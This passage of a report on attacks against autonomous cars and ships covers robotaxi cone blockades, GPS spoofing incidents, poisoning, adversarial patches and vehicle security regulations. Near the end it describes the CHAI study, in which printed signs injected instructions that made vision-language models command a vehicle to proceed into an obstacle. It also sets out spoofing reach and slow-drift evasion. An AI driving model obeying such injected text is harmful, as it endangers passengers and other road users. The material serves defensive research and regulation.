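A car that drove through suspicious-looking cones would be harder to trap but more dangerous. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June 2026 after several of them drove into construction zones on freeways, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper. In September, a driverless Waymo entered a Denver street market while stallholders were setting up, but nobody was hurt. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two versions of how it got in. The organisers said the car drove around the barricades. A television station reported that someone had moved the barricades aside for stallholders, and that the car followed one of their vehicles past a "Road Closed" sign.

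Blockades are also very rare compared with roadworks, which makes an automatic exception hard to justify. Suppose, for illustration, a fleet meets 10,000 genuine roadworks and five blockades a week, and its software misidentifies only one in 1,000. The software would free up to five trapped cars a week, but it would also send about ten into real roadworks. It would have to be extremely accurate for the exception to be worthwhile.

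Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make driving software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, a car may stay stopped when moving would be safe. In a blockade, letting a person decide whether to move is better than making the software less cautious.

### Giving remote staff a way to free a car

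A remote worker can recognise a blockade from actions the car's software was never trained to interpret, such as a man taking traffic cones and then a carton of eggs out of the boot of his car. The worker needs footage from the minute before the robotaxi stopped as well as the live picture, because cones already in place look much the same whoever put them there.

The worker also needs a command that lets the car cross the cones. An intruder in the control centre could use this command to send cars into real roadworks, so it should apply to one car at a time, limit the car to a few metres at walking pace and leave collision avoidance switched on. If a parked car blocks the way ahead and traffic blocks the way back, no command will help, and the worker should reassure any passengers, call the police and send a crew.

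When someone traps several cars at once, the number of staff affects how long the cars stay stuck. If ten cars stop and each takes a worker five minutes to free, one worker needs 50 minutes to free them all, while five workers need 10 minutes. Staff should also be able to route the rest of the fleet away from the area, because the San Francisco protesters waited for cars on routes where they knew the cars would pass.

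Before a service opens in a new city, the head of remote operations should stage blockades with cones and a parked car, and record how long staff take to free the robotaxi. In one trial, the head should also cut the robotaxi's mobile connection, so that remote staff cannot help and the time depends on how quickly a crew can reach it.

### How ships receive false positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and civilian signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS) usually carry no proof of where they came from.

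Jamming drowns satellite navigation signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can see that it has. Spoofing is harder to notice. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) describes how a transmitter sends imitations stronger than the real signals. The receiver calculates a false position from them and appears to work normally. The ship's navigation system passes the false position to its AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to nearby ships.

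A transmitter near the ground can reach receivers roughly as far as the radio horizon:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√transmitter height + √antenna height), with both heights in metres

For a transmitter 100 metres up and a ship's antenna 30 metres above the water, this gives about 64 kilometres. For a small uncrewed boat with its antenna at 2 metres, the distance is still 47 kilometres, so a low antenna offers little protection. Every ship in the area can receive the same false signals, and the resulting tracks are often oddly shaped. Ships have appeared to sail in near-perfect circles in the Black Sea and to jump onto straight lines tens of kilometres long in the Red Sea.

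Spoofing on this scale would also disrupt systems that compare sensors. The Plymouth team's DFCR system lowers a contact's score when its AIS and radar positions do not match. If spoofing displaces the AIS positions of every ship in view, many real ships could fail that check at once, even though their radar positions are correct.

### The accidents of 2025

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to spoofing. Before the accident, the ship's reported track followed the same kind of false straight line that other ships' tracks had shown at that spot in January, which a fault in the ship's own receiver would not explain. The tracks do not record what the crew saw or did, so they do not explain why nobody on the bridge noticed in time.

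The evidence is much weaker for the collision of two oil tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Both ships caught fire, and rescuers evacuated *Adalynn*'s 24 crew. There was interference in the area at the time. *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*, by Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, describes sustained interference with *Front Eagle*'s navigation earlier in its voyage. Lloyd's List also reports some interference with the ship's AIS. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* discusses the collision alongside the *MSC Antonia* grounding.

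MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry, citing preliminary information, blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships and drew no link to interference. *Front Eagle*'s owner also called it a navigational incident. The monitoring service TankerTrackers, quoted in Invezz's *navigational error blamed for two oil tanker crash near strait of hormuz* (2025), saw no sign that electronic warfare was responsible.

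Interference might still have contributed, for example by leaving a crew unsure which display to believe, but none of these accounts contains evidence that it did. A widely shared video shows the two ships' AIS tracks turning towards each other, but it doesn't settle the question, because AIS positions come from the same receivers that the interference was disturbing.

Interference continued in 2026, affecting seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, on the night of 29 January (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). The war with Iran then brought widespread interference to the Persian Gulf. *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (RNTF, 2026), published by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, states that interference has caused collisions, fires and groundings. Its supporting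 link is to a June 2025 article about the two accidents above, so the claim is less well supported than it sounds.

### How many ships are affected

Raymaker and colleagues looked for spoofing in the AIS reports of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicts each ship's next position by assuming constant speed and heading. A report is suspicious if it lies more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. The software records an episode only when at least 70 per cent of the reports in half an hour are suspicious.

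It found such episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7 per cent of the total. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. Just over half of these ships had only one episode, but about 8 per cent had 20 or more.

Some of these ships had faulty transmitters, and others probably falsified their own AIS messages, so not all were victims of spoofing. To separate the causes, the team looked for places where the reported positions of many unrelated ships jumped together. It found 31 such hotspots, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22.

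The method also misses many attacks, because it excludes brief episodes, shifts of less than 5 kilometres and anything that affects only one ship. A shift of 500 metres could put a ship on a reef, but it would not be counted. The results also depend on how strict the criteria are. In the Gulf of Mexico hotspot, the strict criteria flagged 13 ships in the peak month, and looser ones flagged 1,196. These figures all predate the war of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many ships receive false positions today.

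### What an uncrewed ship would have lacked

*MSC Antonia* and the two tankers all had crews. A crew can look out of the window, take a compass bearing on a lighthouse, compare the radar picture with the chart, or radio a nearby ship to ask whether its position looks wrong too. An uncrewed ship can make only the checks its designers gave it. An operator ashore might see the same false position on a map and have no reason to doubt it.

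An autopilot can also steer a ship off course in response to a false position. If a spoofer makes a ship appear 1 kilometre to the left of its planned route, the autopilot steers right until the display shows the ship back on the route. The ship is then actually 1 kilometre to the right of the route, perhaps on a reef.

Software can easily reject a sudden jump in a ship's reported position, since a ship that appears to move 5 kilometres in a minute would be travelling at 162 knots. A slow drift is harder to detect. If the false position moves away from the true one at 1 knot, the difference looks like an ordinary tidal current, but the error reaches 1.85 kilometres after an hour.

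To detect the drift, the ship needs information that does not come from satellites. It can measure its distance from a charted headland by radar, or compare the depth under its hull with the chart. If the chart shows 60 metres at the reported position and the echo sounder measures 15, one of them is wrong, and the ship should slow down. Having a crew does not guarantee safety, since *MSC Antonia* ran aground with people on board. An uncrewed ship could do better than a crew at comparing these measurements, because software can repeat the comparison every second for the whole voyage.

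In October 2026, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told the maritime sector to plan for the loss of satellite navigation and practise alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). For an uncrewed vessel, this means sea trials in which the head of testing can switch off the satellite receiver, then feed the navigation software a slowly drifting position and record how far the vessel strays before the software detects the error. Fitting a backup may also lower an owner's insurance costs. RNTF reports that DNK, which insures Norwegian ships against war risks, gives discounts to customers who supplement GPS with a positioning service from the satellite company Iridium.

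### Patches, poisoned data and ordinary hacking

None of these incidents involved an adversarial patch or poisoned data. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks in tests, in which two production cars read street-art pictures as signs and a flag hid a vessel from a poisoned detector in Plymouth.

Criminals and hostile states break into ships' computers by conventional means. In August 2026, the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two ships in the Gulf of Mexico after signs that hackers had entered the ships' networks, according to a Reuters report excerpted in RNTF's *Two US-bound ships hacked* (2026). Riviera, a shipping publisher, reports that malware from a memory stick shut down one ship's engine management system. In another case, fake messages that appeared to come from port control made a ship miss its berthing slot.

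These incidents matter to operators of AI models even though they were not attacks on models. An intruder who can reach an autonomous ship's engine controls may also be able to reach the computer that holds its detector, and could then replace the model or alter the images that engineers will use to retrain it.

### What a lack of reports can show

The cone blockades were easy to discover because the cars filmed a man throwing eggs at them. An adversarial patch that makes a car brake leaves much less evidence. The passenger feels a jolt, and the log contains a false detection that an engineer reviewing it may attribute to glare.

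Even obvious attacks may not reach the authorities. Waymo's investigator reported seven of at least 30 incidents in Denver, or about a quarter, although some of the others may have happened after the report. If operators recognised one patch attack in ten and reported a quarter of those, the authorities would learn of only 2.5 per cent of attacks.

| Share of attacks that become known | Attacks needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
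|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 40% | 6 |

Under the lowest assumption, a year without reports would be unsurprising even if dozens of attacks had occurred. It would rule out little more than widespread attacks. A lack of reports is stronger evidence against attacks that cause serious crashes, because investigators examine those crashes closely and would have a fair chance of finding a strange poster or a false detection.

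Robotaxi companies could get better at recognizing attacks by comparing incidents across their fleets, an approach drawn from the study of ship spoofing. A faulty transmitter probably explains one ship's impossible position, but probably not 50 unrelated ships jumping at the same place and time. Similarly, if one car brakes for an object that isn't there, the cause could be almost anything, but if nine cars brake beside the same billboard in a week, someone should inspect the billboard. This method would not catch an attack on a single car, just as Raymaker and colleagues could not detect spoofing aimed at a single ship.

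### Ranking threats by ease and gain

The incidents in service provide some real evidence for the ranking by ease, gain and harm that RED-AI calls for.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a car | A few cones | A stopped car and publicity | Denver and San Francisco |
| Jamming | A transmitter | A halt to work across an area | Survey ships in the Persian Gulf |
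| Spoofing satellite signals | A stronger transmitter and false signals | False positions for many ships | *MSC Antonia* |
| Network intrusion | A way into the vehicle's or owner's computers | Stolen data, and possibly control | Ships boarded in August 2026 |
| Adversarial patch | A pattern that works on the target's model | One hidden or invented object | Tests on production cars |
| Poisoning | Access to training data or a supplier | A hidden weakness in every copy of the model | The Plymouth flag trial |

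A robotaxi company should therefore plan for attacks with traffic cones before attacks with adversarial patches. Poisoning deserves more effort than its ease ranking in the table suggests, because one successful attack can affect a whole fleet. The ranking will also change, as image generators have already made it easier to design pictures that cars mistake for signs.

Blocking and jamming attack availability, a vehicle's ability to do its work at all. Tests of a model's accuracy do not measure this. In MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026), the chief executive of the Dutch survey company Fugro says its ships in the Gulf sometimes cannot do the work they have because jamming leaves them without navigation. Disruption linked to the Iran war cost the company €25 million in earnings in 2026, though that figure also includes losses from restrictions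 on ship movements and from projects that clients changed. Fugro has begun fitting antennas and software that filter out jamming signals.

An operator can set a target for availability, as it does for accuracy. For a robotaxi, the target might limit the time from an unplanned stop until the car is moving again or off the road. An average can hide the worst cases. If 99 stops last one minute each and one lasts three hours, the average is under three minutes, but an ambulance may have been stuck behind the car that stopped for three hours. The head of operations should therefore review the longest stops one by one.

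### Turning incidents into updates

Vehicles that run the same software share its weaknesses, but a repair prompted by one vehicle's mistake can be applied to the whole fleet, whereas a human driver's lesson does not automatically pass to other drivers. In May 2026, an incident involving one robotaxi on a flooded road led Waymo to recall about 3,800 vehicles, a month before the recall over construction zones.

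Fixing one error can make the opposite error more likely. Making cars more cautious around cones after a construction-zone incident may also make them easier to trap. A change that helps trapped cars escape may cause others to drive into roadworks. The team should keep recordings of both kinds of incident and test every new release against all of them. For each incident, the owner of the planning software should record which release changed the behaviour and whether the mistake has come back.

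No single company can update the systems on every ship's bridge, so owners have to share warnings. *MSC Antonia* ran aground where AIS data had shown false positions months earlier, in January. A British maritime security office warned ships of increased interference near the Strait of Hormuz the day before the tankers collided. An uncrewed ship's voyage planner could load such warnings automatically, keep the ship farther from shoals in areas of known interference and rely more on radar there. The operator should also report any false positions the ship receives, even when its other sensors catch the error, because the next ship to pass may not have the same sensors.

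## Regulations that require security from design to retirement

NCSC's principles are voluntary, but companies must meet two United Nations regulations, one on cybersecurity and one on software updates, to sell a new car in the European Union. Both deal mainly with networks and control units, so carmakers have to work out how far they apply to attacks on learned models. Rules for autonomous ships are newer and mostly voluntary. An article of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples, but it does not apply directly to cars or marine equipment.

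The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who must follow it | Attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force | Carmakers selling where it applies | Covers false satellite signals and sensor interference, but does not mention machine learning |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | In force | Carmakers selling where it applies | Protects the delivery of a new model, not the model's resistance to attack |
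| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Passed a vote in June 2026; countries can still object | Nobody yet | Builds on Regulations 155 and 156 |
| UN global technical regulation, automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Nobody until countries write it into their own law | Builds on Regulations 155 and 156 |
| IMO's MASS Code | In effect since July 2026, voluntary | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Covers cyber interference and unexpected inputs |
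| Class rules E26 and E27 | In force | Larger ships ordered since July 2024 | Cover ships' computers and networks |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, with its duties postponed | Providers of "high-risk" AI, with exceptions for vehicles and marine equipment | Names poisoning and adversarial examples |

### Approving the carmaker, then the car

Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires two approvals.

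The first concerns the company. A national approval authority examines the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for finding and handling risks and responding to attacks. The system must cover development, production and a "post-production" phase, which lasts until no vehicle of that type is still in operation. It must also cover risks from suppliers. The system's certificate is valid for at most three years.

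The second approval is for each vehicle type. The carmaker assesses the risks, protects the vehicle against them and tests the protection. The authority checks the documents, then tests a vehicle against a sample of the risks, either alone or with the carmaker. It must refuse approval if the carmaker did not do enough testing of its own.

After the sale, the carmaker must keep monitoring for attacks and new weaknesses, partly through data from the vehicles, and fix serious problems "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must report what it found and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the carmaker's certificate, and the carmaker may then lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

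A company can fulfil these duties only while it exists. In May 2026, Germany submitted a paper on what happens to vehicles on the road when their manufacturer closes and can no longer support them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A car with a learned driving model would then keep any weaknesses that remained after its last update, and attackers would continue to find more of them.

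### How far the threat list reaches

An annex to Regulation 155 lists about 30 kinds of threat that carmakers must consider, with a protective measure for each. Most concern servers, wireless links, updates and control units, but some resemble the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Closest entry in the list | Listed measure | Would the measure work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation | Verify that messages are genuine | Only if the signals carry proof of origin, which civilian GPS signals usually do not |
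| Laser or sound aimed at a sensor | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | No, because the attacker does not log in to anything |
| Model altered before an update | Software manipulated before the update process | Secure update procedures | Mostly |
| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Best practice in development | Only if that includes checking the training data |
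| Adversarial patch on a road sign | Perhaps information from an untrusted source | Verify that messages are genuine | No, because a road sign has no digital signature |

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The stronger reading is that this includes a sticker on a stop sign, because carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and the annex lists interference with the vehicle's safe operation as a possible effect of an attack. A carmaker could still argue that the sticker falls outside the definition because it leaves every component of the car intact.

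Once a carmaker identifies patches as a risk, it cannot simply rely on the weak measures in the table. Where a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires another that is appropriate. The annex even suggests comparing data from different sources to catch manipulated sensor data, although in an entry about people who tamper with monitoring systems such as mileage trackers. The gap is therefore in the threats listed. A security engineer who works through the list line by line could finish without considering poisoned images or printed patterns, and should add both by name.

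Regulators can change the list. A 2024 amendment improved its explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But when regulators prepared dozens of existing regulations for amendment in June 2026, the ones listed in a Council of the EU document did not include 155 or 156.

### Software updates under Regulation 156

Regulation 156 similarly requires a certificate for the company's update process and an approval for the vehicle type. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must record what the update changes, check that it is compatible with the software already in the target vehicles, and decide whether it affects anything an authority has approved, such as automatic braking. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the authority first.

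The vehicle must verify that an update is genuine and unaltered. If an over-the-air update fails partway through, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An identification number called the RXSWIN links the installed software to its approval, so an inspector can look up which approved version a vehicle should have.

These rules make it hard for an intruder to send a tampered model to a whole fleet. But a signature offers little protection if someone poisoned the model before the carmaker signed it.

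The regulations also leave room for judgement about retraining. Retraining can change how a detector responds to every image, even if the surrounding code stays the same. A carmaker should therefore treat new parameters as a change to the detector's function rather than as routine data, and repeat its attack tests. The UN working group on cybersecurity may sort updates into categories, according to its mandate on GlobalAutoRegs. A separate category for retrained models would settle how carmakers must treat them.

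### Two ISO documents and the gap between them

Neither regulation explains in detail how to do the engineering, so carmakers turn to standards. VicOne says they widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from the first concept to decommissioning. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, work out possible routes of attack, and rate each by its impact and feasibility. The method can handle an adversarial patch only if engineers think of that attack.

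ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data, the testing of models and the monitoring of their performance in service. It is a "publicly available specification", which goes through a quicker process than a full standard. It mainly addresses mistakes caused by gaps in a model's data or design, rather than by attacks.

The cybersecurity team and the AI safety team can therefore both miss an attack on a model. The cybersecurity team may treat the detector as a file to protect from tampering, while the AI safety team estimates how often it fails in rain or low sun. Perhaps neither team considers who could make it fail on purpose. A carmaker can close this gap during design by giving both teams the same list of ways the model can fail and requiring each team to sign off on every entry.

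### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, countries voted for identical rules on automated driving under two agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties. Under a 1998 agreement, countries write a global technical regulation into their own law.

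Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, still had one formal step to pass in December, although headlines had called the rules adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the 62 countries object, which means at least 13. That seems very unlikely after a unanimous vote, and officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

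*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support this claim with simulation, track tests, road tests and technical assessments, and must record data around safety-related events. The article describes cybersecurity as a duty throughout the lifecycle, in line with Regulations 155 and 156, and mentions no separate test for attacks on models.

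The comparison with a human driver could still be useful, because a competent driver would ignore a street-art picture that a car mistakes for a speed limit. The rules aim to prevent deaths and injuries that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Once researchers have published a pattern that makes cars brake, a manufacturer will find it hard to call the next such incident unforeseeable. Regulators could clarify this in their guidance on the rules, which they were still revising for a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

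### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model's cybersecurity before it goes on sale. The road-safety agency NHTSA publishes voluntary advice on cybersecurity and can require a recall if a weakness amounts to a safety defect. It also asked for public comments on the draft global rules, partly to decide whether to act at home. The firmest American rule, from the Commerce Department, bars automated-driving software from companies with close ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. This may keep out some deliberately planted backdoors, but the rule includes no test for backdoors in the remaining software.

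China's rules are more prescriptive than the UN's. Its mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, GB 44495 and GB 44496, have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. GB 44495 includes specific tests, whereas Regulation 155 lets carmakers and authorities choose them. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate said the country is also preparing a national rule on automated driving that starts from the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

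### Ships: a voluntary code and binding class rules

IMO plans to keep its Code for autonomous ships voluntary until 2032 and will meanwhile collect experience from ships that use it. Work on the binding version should continue in 2028, with adoption by July 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

The adopted text of the Code appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code covers cargo ships under the main safety convention, SOLAS, and excludes warships. IMO invites governments to apply it to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnes "as far as practicable". An experimental naval drone boat such as Bauza, or a small survey boat, could therefore operate without anyone applying the Code to it.

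IMO's announcement describes the ships as "AI-enabled", but chapters 1 to 23 of the Code refer only to software and do not mention machine learning or adversarial attacks. Several provisions are still useful against them:

- The test plan should include "incorrect and unexpected inputs", which could cover a vessel with a patch on its hull.
- The risk assessment should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as false satellite signals do.
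- The ship should have a way to detect cyber interference.
- An inspector should survey the ship again after an update that may affect the security of its software.

A shipbuilder could satisfy the first provision by testing the software with missing or garbled data but never with an adversarial patch. The government that approves the ship also approves the test plan, so its officials are in the best position to ask for more tests.

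At the session that adopted the Code, IMO also took a small step against false AIS messages by adopting performance standards for VDES, a newer radio system that should be able to authenticate AIS messages. SOLAS amendments that add VDES to the equipment rules should take effect in January 2028. Authentication would expose messages that someone ashore sends in the name of a nonexistent tanker. If a real tanker's satellite navigation receiver picked up false signals, the ship would send a genuine message with a false position, which authentication would not detect.

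Binding cyber rules for ships come from classification societies, private organisations that inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. Owners can hardly avoid these societies, because insurers and governments rely on their certificates. The societies' international association, IACS, applies two requirements, E26 and E27, to larger ships on international voyages with building contracts signed on or after 1 July 2024. E26 covers the ship as a whole and requires its designers, builders and owner to identify and protect its computer systems, and to detect, respond to and recover from incidents. E27 requires individual systems to have security features such as user accounts, malware protection and event logs.

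Footnotes in IMO's Code refer to both. The two documents would make it harder for an intruder to replace a detector or alter its video, but neither addresses a misleading object in front of the camera. They may not apply to an older ship converted to autonomous operation, depending on when the ship was ordered.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article also mentions backup plans for failures, and requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to guard against outputs that corrupt later training.

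Article 15 of the EU AI Act is clearer about what an attacker might do to a model than anything in the UN regulations or the IMO's Code. But it does not apply directly to cars or marine equipment, because Article 2 leaves them to their own safety laws and applies only a few of the Act's other provisions to them. Instead, the Act amended the laws on vehicle approval and marine equipment so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new detailed rules under those laws for AI that serves as a safety component.

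Article 15 could therefore shape a future rule on car cameras, but until the Commission writes one, authorities cannot refuse to approve a car on the grounds that its maker ignored the article. The law on marine equipment is also narrow. It covers only equipment that international conventions require ships to carry, which may not include a lookout camera with a learned detector.

Article 15 does cover some systems outside the vehicle, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

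A carmaker can still use the article's list now by asking a model supplier to state in the contract what it has done about each attack listed. A supplier that also sells high-risk AI in Europe will have to prepare much of that evidence anyway.

### A newly published attack

Suppose that in February researchers publish a printable pattern that hides a stationary lorry from a popular public object detector when fixed to the lorry's rear doors. A carmaker built its own detector by fine-tuning that public one. The company that supplied the lookout camera on an autonomous cargo ship did the same, and a similar pattern might hide a barge from that camera.

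Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to monitor for new threats and judge whether its existing protection still works. The carmaker must then update its risk assessment. One way to rate an attack's feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434 considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment it requires. If this attack might have required a specialist and months of work in January but requires a printer and a ladder in March, the carmaker has to raise the feasibility rating, even though the car hasn't changed.

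Next, the carmaker should test the pattern on a complete car, because the radar may still detect the lorry. If the car brakes in time at every speed, the carmaker can record the result and improve the detector at the next regular retraining. If it does not, the "reasonable timeframe" matters, and the regulation does not specify whether that means a week or a year. The carmaker could quickly lower the automated system's maximum operating speed, then take longer to retrain the detector.

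Both changes are software updates under Regulation 156. The new detector probably affects approved functions, so the carmaker will need the authority's agreement before releasing it. Without that request, the authority might not hear of the attack for 11 months if the carmaker filed its last yearly report in January, although the regulation calls for earlier reports "if relevant". The duties also cover models the carmaker no longer makes. If their computers are too old to run the new detector, the lower speed may have to be permanent.

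The ship operator has fewer firm duties. IMO's Code calls for companies to deal with security risks throughout the software's life but does not specifically require them to follow published research, set a deadline for repairs or report new threats every year. The operator probably cannot retrain the supplier's model, but it can stop using the camera as the main lookout near ports and have a remote operator keep watch there instead. Under the Code, it should then revise its description of how the ship operates and repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. When the supplier delivers a new detector, the ship should have an additional survey if the update may affect the software's security. Until 2032, the operator has to do all this only if the ship's government makes the Code a condition of approval.

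The carmaker and the ship operator may also never hear from each other. The carmaker reports to a vehicle authority, and Regulation 155 does not require that authority to warn shipping companies. The supplier of the ship's camera knows which public model it started from, so the operator's purchase contract should require the supplier to pass on any published attack on that model within a fixed number of days.

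### Do audits measure resistance to attack?

Critics often say these rules reward good paperwork. A carmaker could hold a valid certificate, keep perfect records and still sell a car that a poster can trick into stopping. The new rules on automated driving go further in this direction. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

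The criticism does not fully apply to Regulation 155, which requires authorities to test a real vehicle as well as check documents. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) audits the company separately from assessing and testing the vehicle, with a different report for each. But these tests check that the carmaker has installed the protection it described, and they focus on the risks that the carmaker's own assessment rates as high.

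An attack that the carmaker underrates can easily escape testing. Suppose a carmaker lists 200 risks and rates 30 of them high, and the authority tests 20 of those 30 and five of the other 170. A high-rated risk then has a 67 per cent chance of being tested, and any other risk has about a 3 per cent chance. If the carmaker considers adversarial patches too exotic to rate highly, the authority will probably never test the vehicle against them.

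Regulators have good reasons to avoid fixed tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the UN rules call for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of one performance figure. According to AUTOCRYPT, no single test method can show that a driving system is safe. A fixed test can also become outdated. If regulators had responded to the stop-sign stickers of 2017 by requiring cars to resist them, most of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested would probably have passed, but the test would not have covered the later street-art signs. Carmakers could also train a detector on the patterns in the official test and leave it vulnerable to all others. Process rules at least require a company to respond to attacks that nobody knew about when it received its approval.

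These are reasons not to fix the patterns in a test, but a regulator could still measure resistance by specifying the attacker's knowledge, time and resources instead. For example, independent testers might receive the perception model and a description of its defences, have two weeks to prepare, and be allowed printed patterns of up to one square metre. They would then run their best attacks on a test track and count how often the car did something dangerous. The patterns would change with every approval, so a carmaker could not prepare for them.

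Such a test would be expensive, and its result would depend on the testers' skill. Two authorities might reach different verdicts on the same car, and a carmaker could apply to the more lenient one, since other countries would have to accept its approval. Regulation 155 already partly addresses this by requiring authorities to share their methods and the minimum performance they accept for each requirement, and by letting other authorities object. They could use this procedure to agree on minimum performance against attacks on perception without rewriting the regulation.

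The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new UN regulations the beginning of an evolving framework (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). A carmaker can already commission the independent test itself before each approval, put the results in its safety case, and rate adversarial patches as a high risk so that the authority is likely to check them.

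## Driving systems built on language models, and when to revise the principles

Most published principles assume that one model detects objects and other software decides how to respond. Some newer cars instead use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and produces a path for the car. Because such a model can read, an attacker can try to mislead it with words on an ordinary printed sign.

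### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind from the chip company NVIDIA. The model receives images from several cameras, a record of the car's recent movement and, optionally, text such as "turn right at the next junction". Software converts these inputs into tokens, the small units of data that language models process, and arranges them in one sequence. A language model trained on both images and text then continues the sequence. It first writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking, and then produces tokens for the planned movement. A second network turns those tokens into a path of 64 points, spaced a tenth of a second apart, that covers about six seconds.

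Writing the explanation first seems to improve the driving. Compared with a version that only predicted paths, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation. A smaller successor, Alpamayo 2 Edge, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on an onboard computer to turn images into a path, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). It saves time by writing explanations only when needed.

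The Chinese carmaker XPeng has already put its second-generation vision-language-action model in customers' cars. ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026) reports that XPeng has tested the model in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and has begun carrying passengers in robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

In Europe, the ride-hailing company Bolt plans to run at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis on NVIDIA's Alpamayo software, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, 2026). Mercedes-Benz and Volvo Cars are adopting Alpamayo too. But none of these European projects is yet a full commercial service on public roads (Potter, *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*).

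### Signs that give orders

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that made general-purpose models give dangerous commands. They tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. Another language model proposed short phrases, and an optimiser chose the phrase and colours that worked on many images. The attacker had to know the instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model, but nothing about the model's internals.

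In one test, the researchers added signs to recorded street images and passed the images to DriveLM, a system that queries a model about the scene before choosing an action. In another, they put a printed sign on or beside an obstacle in front of a small robot car. The correct command was to stop, but the sign carried an instruction to proceed.

| Test | Model | Attacker's command without a sign | Attacker's command with a sign |
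|---|---|---|---|
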